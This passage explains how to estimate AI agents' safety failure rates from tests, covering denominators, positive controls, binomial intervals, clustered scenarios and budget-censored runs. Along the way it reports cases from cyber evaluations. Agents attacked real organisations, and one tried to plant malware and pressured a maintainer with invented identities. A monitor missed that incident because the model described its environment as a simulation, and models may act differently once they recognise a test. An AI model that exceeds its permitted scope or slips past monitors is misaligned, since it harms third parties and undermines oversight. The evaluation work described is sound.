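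Readers can't tell from the finished list how much is missing. Kumar and colleagues conclude that they can't use their duplicates to work out how many events went undisclosed. Ecologists can use overlap to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many in a second catch have marks. If half of them do, the first catch was probably about half the population. This calculation assumes that the two catches are independent and that every animal has a similar chance of being caught. But incident sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random, and a failure that nobody noticed can't appear in any of them.

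Well-funded testers miss hazards too. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company later acknowledged that its pre-release testing had never included a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such exercises and thinks other gaps probably remain.

### A benchmark with an attacker in every case

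Kumar and colleagues also used their registry to look for gaps in InjecAgent, the benchmark for injected instructions. They classed 92 events in the registry as safety failures, meaning that no attacker triggered them, and 87 of these did real harm. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's base cases contain an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns. An agent could pass all of them and still cause harm without an attacker, for example by deleting a database while trying to repair a search box.

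The number of cases also makes InjecAgent look more varied than it is. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker cases. Kumar and colleagues divide agent systems into 12 types and matched the cases to three: 434 to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. The other nine types, which include multi-agent systems and long-term memory stores, had no cases. The matching involves judgement, because InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic framework.

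The figure of 92 somewhat overstates the contrast. Only 38 of those events involved a generative AI agent that acted itself, and about half came from autonomous physical machines without generative AI, which a benchmark for language-model agents need not cover. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced which events they collected and how they labelled them. But even 38 events are enough to show that the hazard exists, and InjecAgent has no test case for it.

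This registry is not enough to show how common events without an attacker are. They make up 19% of its entries, but 86% of the 72 real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued. The registry includes many vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which nearly always involve an attacker, and the other catalogue includes none.

InjecAgent may still be a good test of injections, but it would be a mistake to present its result as an agent's overall failure rate. To cover accidents, a tester would vary the workload, the state of the data, the agent's permissions and the errors it has to recover from, without adding any attacker's text.

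### Whether to count runs that never reached the hazard

For the payment row, the 95% upper limit is 4.9% if the developer counts all 60 runs and 6.4% if the developer counts only the 45 exposed ones. Both figures are correct, but they are limits on different rates:

failure rate per run = share of runs exposed × failure rate per exposed run

A customer whose invoices and software resemble those in the test needs the failure rate across all runs. If the agent would reach the payment step more often in the customer's system than in the test, the failure rate among runs that reached that step is more useful.

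Whether the other 15 runs belong in the denominator depends on what stopped the agent. If a mock login page failed to load, no agent could have paid anyone, so the run contains no information about payments. Keeping such runs makes the upper limit too low. But if the agent stopped to ask the user because the recipient looked suspicious, it did what the developer wanted, and dropping the run omits a success.

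This bias can be large enough to reverse a comparison, as two invented versions of the agent show. In 60 runs, the cautious version asks the user about the recipient in 20 and pays in the other 40, 4 of them wrongly. The hasty version pays in all 60 runs, 5 of them wrongly. The cautious version has the lower failure rate per run (6.7% against 8.3%) but the higher rate per exposed run (10% against 8.3%). A developer who counted only exposed runs would choose the hasty version, even though it made more wrong payments in the same number of runs.

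Keeping every run can also mislead. An agent that can't complete the payment form will never pay the wrong recipient, and a tester could mistake its incompetence for safety. When a later version can complete the form, the failure rate may jump even though the agent is no less careful about recipients.

The developer therefore has to sort the unexposed runs by cause. Suppose the login page failed in 9 of the 15 and the agent stopped to query the recipient in the other 6. If the developer drops the 9 and keeps the 6, 51 runs remain and the upper limit is 5.7%. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug. They usually analyse everyone they assigned to the drug, because it may be the reason patients stopped.

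It's easier to decide in advance which runs to count, using an event that comes before any choice by the agent. The developer could count every run in which the invoice with the misleading recipient reached the agent, whatever the agent did next. This removes most of the technical faults without penalising caution. The report should still give the number of these runs, because 60 runs in which the invoice reached the agent only twice would be almost no evidence about payments.

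### Ten runs in 122 and six in 141,006

Two official counts from the summer of 2026 show how much the denominator matters. *Incident Report*, published in August by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malware into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

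Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 runs that found three incidents where a model broke into a real organisation's systems. One incident consisted of four runs against the same organisation, so six runs failed in total. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

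| | AISI | Anthropic, July report |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the denominator | All 122 runs of one exercise | 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which a model could have obtained internet access |
| Internet connection | Open on purpose | Open by mistake in the six failed runs |
| What counted | Unsanctioned action against real targets, successful or not | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| Failed runs | 10 | 6 |
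| Failed runs / runs | 8.2% | 0.004% |

The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous the agents in AISI's test were. All of AISI's agents had an open internet connection. Anthropic's denominator is the number of runs worth searching, and its July report gives no figure for how many of those had a working internet connection. The failure rate among connected runs would be 10% if there were only 60 of them and 0.1% if there were 6,000. AISI also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

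AISI's 8.2% failure rate is an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had such failures in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had them in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had none in a total of 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each, too few to establish that any of them is safe.

The runs also differed in their conditions, and some affected later ones. In some, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as having no permitted solution. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

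On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That search had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs and overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others as severe. Most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with the hazard, so seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is not a meaningful failure rate.

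An exposed count requires records that testers often lack. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment and the network access that was actually in force. A contract that promises an isolated environment can't replace these records, because testers need them most when the environment turns out not to have been isolated.

Readers need the same information to interpret a count of zero. On 31 August, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties", and promised more detail. Readers can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of such attacks without knowing how many runs there were, how many had internet access and how reliably the scan recognises an attack.

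Testers can ensure that an agent faces the critical decision by restarting a run just before it. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes replays that Anthropic published in October. From one point in the transcript of the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is consistent with the 21% from the original runs because it applies only once an agent has reached that point, and most runs may never reach it. The other models were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, which may contain a situation they wouldn't have got into themselves.

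### Positive controls

A test may show no failures because of a fault in the test itself, such as a broken payment button or a scorer that checked the wrong account. A *positive control* checks for such faults by running something known to fail, such as a badly trained agent or a script that performs the harmful action. If the scorer records the control's failure, the failure was reachable and detectable. The reckless scripts in ROGUE-AI are positive controls, and Wang and colleagues accepted a replication only after these scripts had caused the harm.

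Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agent can get the answer to its task only by exploiting a package manager to gain control of a machine with internet access, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and using a stolen access token to read private data. None of the eight production models carried out the attack. As a positive control, Anthropic also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. This variant attacked in 38% of runs, which showed that the attack was possible in the simulation and that a broken step didn't explain the production models' result.

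Anthropic had deliberately made the exploits easy, so lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation for the eight zeros. However, the control shows only that the scenario can expose a model trained to cheat, not that it would expose one with a slight tendency to cheat.

A result without failures is stronger evidence that an agent is acceptable when the test often makes unsafe agents fail and rarely makes acceptable ones fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with assumed rates. If an attempt to provoke a failure succeeds against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, a result without a failure is 9 times as likely from an acceptable agent (90%) as from an unsafe one (10%). If the attempt also succeeded against 85% of acceptable agents, that result would be only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable agent (15%) as from an unsafe one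 (10%).

A positive control is used to estimate the first rate. If the control never fails, the tester has no reason to believe that an unsafe agent would have failed either. The control can also overestimate the rate, because an unsafe agent that recognises the test and behaves well in it will fail less often than the control did. Estimating the second rate requires an agent already known to be acceptable, and Kaur considers this rate the harder one to estimate.

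Scorers also need positive controls. AISI tested a cheating monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it would miss, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation, so a failure count based on these results would have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

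The search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, which served as a rough positive control. This is good evidence that the search can detect similar break-ins, but much weaker evidence that it can detect attacks that look different.

### How test conditions differ from ordinary use

A test that reaches every hazard on the list may still present those hazards in forms that rarely occur in use. In July 2026, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing language models, with 9,089 real user queries from a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words that texts share and by numerical representations of their meaning, with higher scores for more similar texts. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with the users'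 queries.

The dataset represents ordinary conversation, which nobody designed these benchmarks to resemble. The benchmarks could still be very close to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against. The comparison also covers only requests to chatbots, so it leaves out the tools, permissions and data that determine what an agent can damage. Failure rates could also be the same for both kinds of text, despite the difference in wording.

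As Kaur argues, a low failure rate in a test puts no limit on the rate in use unless the tester can justify a link between the two. Suppose the office agent fails on every scanned invoice and on nothing else. If scans make up 1 in 1,000 of the test runs and half of a customer's invoices, the failure rate is 0.1% in the test and 50% for the customer.

Tests can also make an agent look worse than it would be in ordinary use. AISI and Anthropic both ran their models without the filters that protect the public versions, and Anthropic found that its filters would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. In Anthropic's later simulations of this type of cyber exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. But the program that ran the simulations was set up to provoke such actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often an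 agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear limits.

Agents may also act differently because they recognise a test, which can raise or lower the failure rate. A model might behave better when it detects an evaluation, but the opposite seems to have happened in Anthropic's simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model treated some part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The models were right about that, so the simulation can't show what they would do if they believed everything was real.

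## Trial counts and uncertainty intervals

The office agent failed in 16 of 200 wrong-target runs and in 2 of 1,000 injection runs. Testers can calculate a 95% interval for each rate in several ways, and the choice of method matters for the injection runs.

Most interval formulas start from the *binomial model*, which describes a series of trials that each end in failure or no failure. If each of n trials fails with probability p, the probability of exactly x failures is

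P(x failures) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

With a true rate of 8%, 200 trials produce 16 failures on average, but anything from 9 to 23 would be unremarkable.

The binomial model assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure and that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. Agent tests rarely meet either assumption, because some scenarios are harder than others and testers run each scenario several times. Unequal probabilities alone don't invalidate the model. If the developer drew 200 different scenarios at random from a large pool and ran each once, the number of failures would still follow the binomial model, with p as the average failure rate in the pool. The model no longer holds when several runs share a scenario, because an agent that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again.

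### Four intervals for the same count

The formulas below are for independent trials. The observed rate is p̂ = x/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The *normal approximation* is the formula in most introductory textbooks:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The part after z is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. Because the formula calculates it from the observed rate, a test that happens to have few failures also gets a narrow interval.

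The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working backwards from the candidate rates. It keeps every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p itself. The limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the binomial probabilities directly. For 16 failures in 200 trials, the lower limit is the rate at which 16 or more failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests. The upper limit is the rate at which 16 or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. Software finds both as quantiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

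lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

A *Bayesian interval* combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes what the tester considers plausible before the test. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), carries about as much information as one extra trial with half a failure. The 95% interval then runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of

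Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½)

If the model and the prior are right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. The other three methods don't support such a statement about a single interval.

| Method | 16 of 200 | 2 of 1,000 | Coverage at a true rate of 0.2%, 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.2% to 11.8% | −0.08% to 0.48% | 86% |
| Wilson | 5.0% to 12.6% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 95% |
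| Clopper-Pearson | 4.6% to 12.7% | 0.02% to 0.72% | 98% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 4.8% to 12.4% | 0.04% to 0.64% | 98% |

With 16 failures in 200 trials, the choice of method hardly matters. With 2 in 1,000, the normal approximation gives a negative lower limit, and its *coverage*, the share of repeated tests whose interval contains the true rate, is well below 95%. One reason is that 1,000 trials with a true failure rate of 0.2% have a 13.5% chance of producing no failures, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

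Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed by simulation that small evaluations of language models generally have this problem. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller datasets they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also fell short of 95%. It also fails when a test has no failures, because every resample then has no failures either.

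Their simulation probably understates the problem for safety tests, because most of the simulated rates were far from 0 and agents' failure rates are often close to it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. But when failures are rare, a large number of trials isn't enough, because the approximation also needs enough failures. The injection row has only 2 failures in 1,000 runs, so the approximation is unreliable there, as it would be for a small sample.

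The Wilson interval is a good default for describing a rate, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it alongside Bayesian intervals. They consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for routine use, but its guarantee of at least 95% coverage is worth the extra width for rare and severe failures. If the true failure rate were 0.017%, the Wilson interval from 1,000 trials would miss it whenever one or more failures occurred, so its coverage would be 84%.

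The Jeffreys interval suits a tester who wants a probability statement and is willing to defend a prior. The choice of prior matters when there are few failures. Bowyer and colleagues replace the Jeffreys prior with a uniform one, which is equivalent to adding one failure and one success. This raises the upper limit for the injection row from 0.64% to 0.72%. The normal approximation is still useful when there are about ten or more failures, mainly because its standard errors are easy to combine and adjust. The tester should choose the method before seeing the counts, and the report should name it.

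### What counts as one trial

Every formula needs a value for n, and the same test can provide more than one. Anthropic's 2023 model card for its chatbot Claude 2 reportedly counted 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled per prompt, or 1,640 responses in total. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a Wilson interval from 0.5% to 3.1%. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses. Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses would mix the two units and give the lowest rate in that range.

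A rate per prompt also depends on how many times the tester tries each prompt. If every response independently had a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a tester would flag 0.5% of prompts after one response each, 2.5% after five and 9.5% after twenty.

In the wrong-target row, where 8% of runs failed, the share of scenarios with at least one failure could be from 10% (4 of 40, interval 4% to 23%) to 40% (16 of 40, interval 26% to 55%). The rate per run is the figure to use for estimating how likely the agent is to fail on its next run, but a developer deciding how many situations to repair needs the share of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario.

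Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 published evaluations of agents that act over several steps. After merging synonyms, Bouke found 17 different units for an attempt, ranging from one tool call to a minute of running time. An agent that fails on 1% of tool calls is very different from one that fails on 1% of runs, since one run may contain a hundred calls.

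### Runs that share a scenario

The payment row has 60 runs of only four scenarios, 15 runs each. If the agent handles the invoice in one scenario correctly 14 times, a fifteenth success adds little information. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. It is 0 when knowing the scenario doesn't help predict failure and 1 when all runs of a scenario end the same way.

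Correlation increases the variance of the observed rate. Each run shares its scenario with m − 1 others, and each of those pairings adds ρ times the variance of a single run. The variance is therefore larger than the binomial model predicts by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For the payment row, with m = 15 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2. The 60 runs therefore provide about as much information as 60 / 5.2 = 11.5 independent runs. More runs of the same scenarios would barely help, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which here is 4 / 0.3 = 13.3. Sixty different scenarios with one run each would count as 60 independent runs.

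In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the formula on real results. One dataset contains school mathematics problems made from templates, and problems from the same template differ only in details. When Qiu gave a small mathematics model 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score across draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals had almost the same width in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

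The size of ρ depends heavily on what the trials have in common. Qiu estimated 0.74 for mathematics templates but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The payment row uses a value between these, 0.3, but this is only a working assumption because neither study measured agents' safety failures. The simple formula is also inexact. With ρ = 0.74, it gives a standard deviation 2.8 times as large, but the measured factor was 3.5. Most of the gap disappeared when Qiu accounted for drawing from a limited pool of templates.

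A tester with many scenarios can estimate the effect from the results instead of assuming a value for ρ. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add up the surplus or shortfall of failures in each scenario before squaring:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over scenarios of (failures in the scenario − runs in the scenario × p̂)²)

For the wrong-target row, the clustered standard error depends on how the 16 failures were spread across scenarios. If four scenarios had four failures each, it is 3.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.6% to 15.4%. If 16 scenarios had one failure each, it is 1.5 points, and the interval runs from 5.0% to 11.0%. The adjustment was also large in one of Miller's real examples, a reading test with several questions per passage, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

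This method is unreliable when there are few scenarios. Qiu tested it on programming tasks by resampling whole projects. The intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four projects and 53% with two. With one project the figure was 0%, because there was no other project to compare it with. Taking ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to at least 93%. But when a score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage was as low as 76% even with this correction. A count of scenarios with at least one failure has the same form, so testers shouldn't rely on the correction for that count.

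Modeling the differences between scenarios directly is sounder. In the *beta-binomial model*, each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and the runs within a scenario are independent given that rate. With an overall rate of 8%, ρ = 0.3 and five runs per scenario, the model predicts that about 31 of 40 scenarios will have no failures. If all runs were independent, the prediction would be about 26. The pattern of failures across scenarios therefore contains information about ρ.

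To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of candidate pairs, each consisting of an overall rate and a degree of similarity within groups. They weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, then compute the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations with grouped questions, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size, and intervals from clustered standard errors had too little coverage when data were scarce. However, they generated the data from the model they fitted, which gave the method an advantage it may not have on real data.

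The two approaches can give quite different upper limits. For the payment row, which has no failures, treating the 60 runs as 11.5 raises the 95% upper limit from 4.9% to about 23%, but the beta-binomial model with the same ρ gives 14%. The limits differ because the design effect describes only the variance, whereas the model calculates the probability of seeing no failures. The developer can't estimate ρ from a row without failures, so would have to take it from a similar row, such as wrong targets.

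### These scenarios or similar ones

Whether the interval should account for differences between scenarios depends on what the rate is meant to describe. Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed items in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar items. Likewise, the developer may want to know how often the agent fails in these 40 wrong-target scenarios, or how often it would fail in others like them.

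The estimate is often the same for both, but the uncertainty isn't. If the developer repeated the test with the same 40 scenarios, only the randomness of individual runs could change the result. If the developer wrote 40 new scenarios, their difficulty could change it as well. Suppose again that four scenarios produced four failures each and the other 36 produced none:

| What the 8% describes (invented data) | What could vary | Approximate 95% interval |
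|---|---|---|
| These 40 scenarios | The runs | 6% to 10% |
| The population of similar scenarios | The runs and the choice of scenarios | 0.6% to 15.4% |

The first interval is somewhat too narrow, because it treats the 36 scenarios without failures as if the agent could never fail in them.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, compares the methods on results from 22 language models. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of all the results by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval was too wide for the fixed questions because it included variation from sampling questions, even though the set did not change. It was valid for the wider population of questions, but running each question repeatedly narrowed it. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly across the population.

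NIST favours *generalized linear mixed models* for the second purpose. In their basic form, these models express the odds of a correct answer as a combination of the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, with the difficulties drawn from a common distribution. They produced similar estimates with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data.

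An interval for the fixed scenarios is the right one for deciding whether an update has made the agent worse on a standard test. A customer needs the wider interval, but even that covers only scenarios like those in the test, which may not resemble the customer's own folders.

### Runs cut short by a budget

Testers limit the turns, tool calls, time or money that a run can use. If the agent reaches the limit without failing, the tester knows that no failure occurred up to that point, but not whether one would have occurred later. Statisticians call such a run *censored*.

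Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that follow patients for different lengths of time, uses the information from censored runs without assuming how they would have ended. Suppose the developer runs a new task 100 times, limiting a randomly chosen half of the runs to 10 turns and the rest to 20.

| Turns (invented data) | Still running at the start | Failed | Finished safely | Cut off at the end |
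|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| 11–20 | 30 | 6 | 15 | 9 |

Counting 11 failures in 100 runs gives 11%, but this treats all 39 cut-off runs as safe. The calculation should instead go stage by stage:

1. In the first ten turns, 5% of runs fail and 35% finish, so 60% are still going.
2. Of the 30 runs that the developer allowed to continue, 6 fail, or 20%.
3. The 30 runs cut off at turn 10 had been assigned their limit at random, so about 20% of them would have failed in the next ten turns too.
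4. The probability of failure by turn 20 is therefore 5% + 60% × 20% = 17%.

In general, the failure probability up to limit K adds up, over the stages, the chance of still running at the start of each stage times the chance of failing in it. Bouke writes this as

F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + …

where eₜ is the chance that a run still going at stage t fails there, and hₜ is the chance that it ends there for any reason. In the example, h₁ is 40%. Treating the runs that finished safely as if they too had been cut off would give 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%. That would be the failure rate if the agent could never finish a task, which is not what the developer wants to know.

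By turn 20, an estimated 65% of runs would have finished safely, 17% would have failed, and 18% would still be going. The data don't show how the remaining 18% would end, so the failure rate without a turn limit could be anywhere from 17% to 35%, even before allowing for chance. If the agent kept failing and finishing at the same pace as in turns 11–20, the failure rate would be about 22%.

A failure rate therefore depends on the limit on attempts. By Bouke's formula, an agent with a 1% chance of failing and a 1% chance of finishing at each attempt fails in 9% of runs when the limit is 10 attempts and in 43% when the limit is 100. The rate is higher with the larger limit only because the agent can make more attempts.

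The calculation requires a limit that doesn't depend on how a run is going. If an operator stops the runs that look dangerous, the remaining runs are safer than the stopped ones, and the estimate will be too low. A spending cap can have a similar effect if agents in trouble use more text. Bouke adds that an agent that knows its limit may behave differently as it gets close, so results under one budget may not apply to another. Of the 102 evaluations, 90 didn't report whether the agent knew its limit.

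The audit, which covers work published up to 26 September 2026, found that 79 of the 102 evaluations did not separate runs that ran out of budget from runs that failed. Ten separated them fully and ten in part. Merging the two can distort a result in either direction, because a cut-off run may be counted as an unfinished task or as one without harm. In both cases, readers can't work out how many runs were still going at each stage.

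The figure of 79 is uncertain because Bouke counted evaluations that didn't mention the distinction as not making it, and some may have kept records that they didn't publish. When a second reader checked a sample of 30, the two agreed on this kind of question only about three-quarters of the time. Counting the partial and unclear cases would raise the number to 90. The general finding still holds, since only ten evaluations clearly drew the distinction. Drawing it takes little work, because the software that stops a run can also record why it stopped.

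### Several intervals at once

The office agent's table has four rows, each with its own 95% interval. If the intervals were independent and each missed its true rate exactly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses would be 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%. For 10 hazards it would be 40%, and for 20 it would be 64%.

*Bonferroni's correction* keeps the chance that any interval misses the true rate at 5% or less by dividing the 5% among the intervals. With four hazards, each interval has a 1.25% share and becomes a 98.75% interval, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.50. The Wilson interval for wrong targets widens from 5.0–12.6% to 4.4–14.2%. The correction works even when the intervals depend on each other, as they will if all four hazards are tested with the same agent and scorer, but the intervals are then wider than necessary.

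The correction is needed when a claim covers the whole table, such as "all four rates lie within these ranges", or when somebody searches the rows for the most alarming result. A customer who uses the agent only to pay invoices, and reads only that row, can use the ordinary interval. One common decision that uses every row also needs no correction. If the developer will release the agent only when every row's 95% upper limit is below 1%, an agent whose true rate for one hazard is 1% or more will pass that row, and so be released, at most 5% of the time. Adding rows makes the rule stricter. Reports should give the number of intervals and say whether they are corrected, so that readers can widen them if needed.

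### Comparing two agents

Suppose a new version of the office agent fails in 8 of 200 wrong-target runs, half as many as before. The drop is 4 percentage points, but both rates are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference combines the two:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If we treat the runs as independent, this gives a difference of 2.4 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the new version may be much better or no better. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian alternative that is easier to explain. Software draws many plausible rates for each agent and counts how often one agent's rate is lower than the other's. With a uniform prior, the new version has roughly a 95% probability of being better. Checking whether the agents' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for either method, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is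 clear.

Comparisons need more runs than single estimates. The usual sample-size formula for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

runs per agent = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 8% to 4% takes about 550 runs of each version, while estimating the 8% rate to within 4 percentage points takes about 180 runs. With five runs per scenario and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so detecting the drop would take about 1,200 runs of each version.

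Testing both agents on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers. If a scenario is hard for both, its difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. Suppose the developer runs each version once in the same 200 scenarios, and the new version fails only in 8 of the 16 where the old one failed. The interval for the improvement is then 1.3 to 6.7 points, which excludes zero, although the totals are still 16 and 8. The tester has to keep each scenario's result for this comparison. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, works from a table of individual items instead of two overall scores.

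Pairing helps more when the two agents' results agree more closely. In Miller's example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the tester wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions, but the calculation contains a mistake in the variance, and the stated assumptions give about 730. Either way, most specialised safety tests are too small to detect such a difference.

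The number of runs needed quickly becomes impractical when failures are rare. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, which would halve the injection failures, takes about 23,500 independent runs of each version. A developer can get an answer sooner by comparing the versions on scenarios where the old one often failed. But the old version's failure rate in the runs used to choose those scenarios will be partly bad luck, so it will tend to fall in a second test even if nothing has changed. The developer should therefore choose the scenarios from one set of runs and compare the versions on new runs of both.

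## What repeated runs show about variability

The developer ran each of the office agent's wrong-target scenarios five times. Running 200 different scenarios once each would have given a better estimate of the overall failure rate. But only repeated runs show whether the agent fails occasionally in every scenario or every time in a few of them.

### Where the differences come from

Most run-to-run differences start early, with the random choice of words. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* compares pairs of runs token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median pair first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one task, two runs of another model at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. After that, the plan in one run was to search for a particular piece of code, and the plan in the other was to check the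 source code in general. The first run looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, includes a natural experiment on how much results vary between runs at temperature zero. One version of the agent got feedback from a simulated user after a failed first attempt, and the other got none. The feedback couldn't affect first attempts, so both versions should have had the same first-attempt results. In 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one version and failed in the other. With a second model, this happened in 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

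Tools and services also change between runs. A web search can return different pages an hour later, and a company that hosts a model can alter the software behind it without changing the model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the agent versions and model names for their 584 runs, but they couldn't record which build of a model had answered. Scale AI, which builds agents for businesses, adds that providers process many customers' requests together, and that the other requests in a batch can affect which parts of a model handle each request.

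The scorer's judgments can vary too. When Scale AI used language models to judge a student-assistant chatbot, the results of the same test changed by up to 10–15% from one day to the next. Using three judges with slightly different prompts cut the variance by at least half.

A tester can measure how much the scorer adds to the variation between runs by scoring the same finished runs twice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the programs on flights the agents had never seen. When they retrained and rescored some of the programs, the scores changed by only about 0.0002, while separate runs typically differed by about 0.01. Nearly all of the variation therefore came from the agents and the services they used.

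### Two agents that both fail 10% of the time

Suppose agent A has a 10% chance of failing in every scenario, while agent B always fails in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the others. If the developer draws scenarios at random and runs each once, every trial has a 10% chance of failure with either agent, so no analysis of the results could distinguish the two agents.

With five runs per scenario, the difference is obvious:

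| Result for one scenario over five runs | Agent A | Agent B, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 90% |
| One to four failures | 41% | 0% |
| Five failures | 0.001% | 10% |

Agent B's figures are averages because a random set of 40 scenarios might contain two of its problem scenarios or seven.

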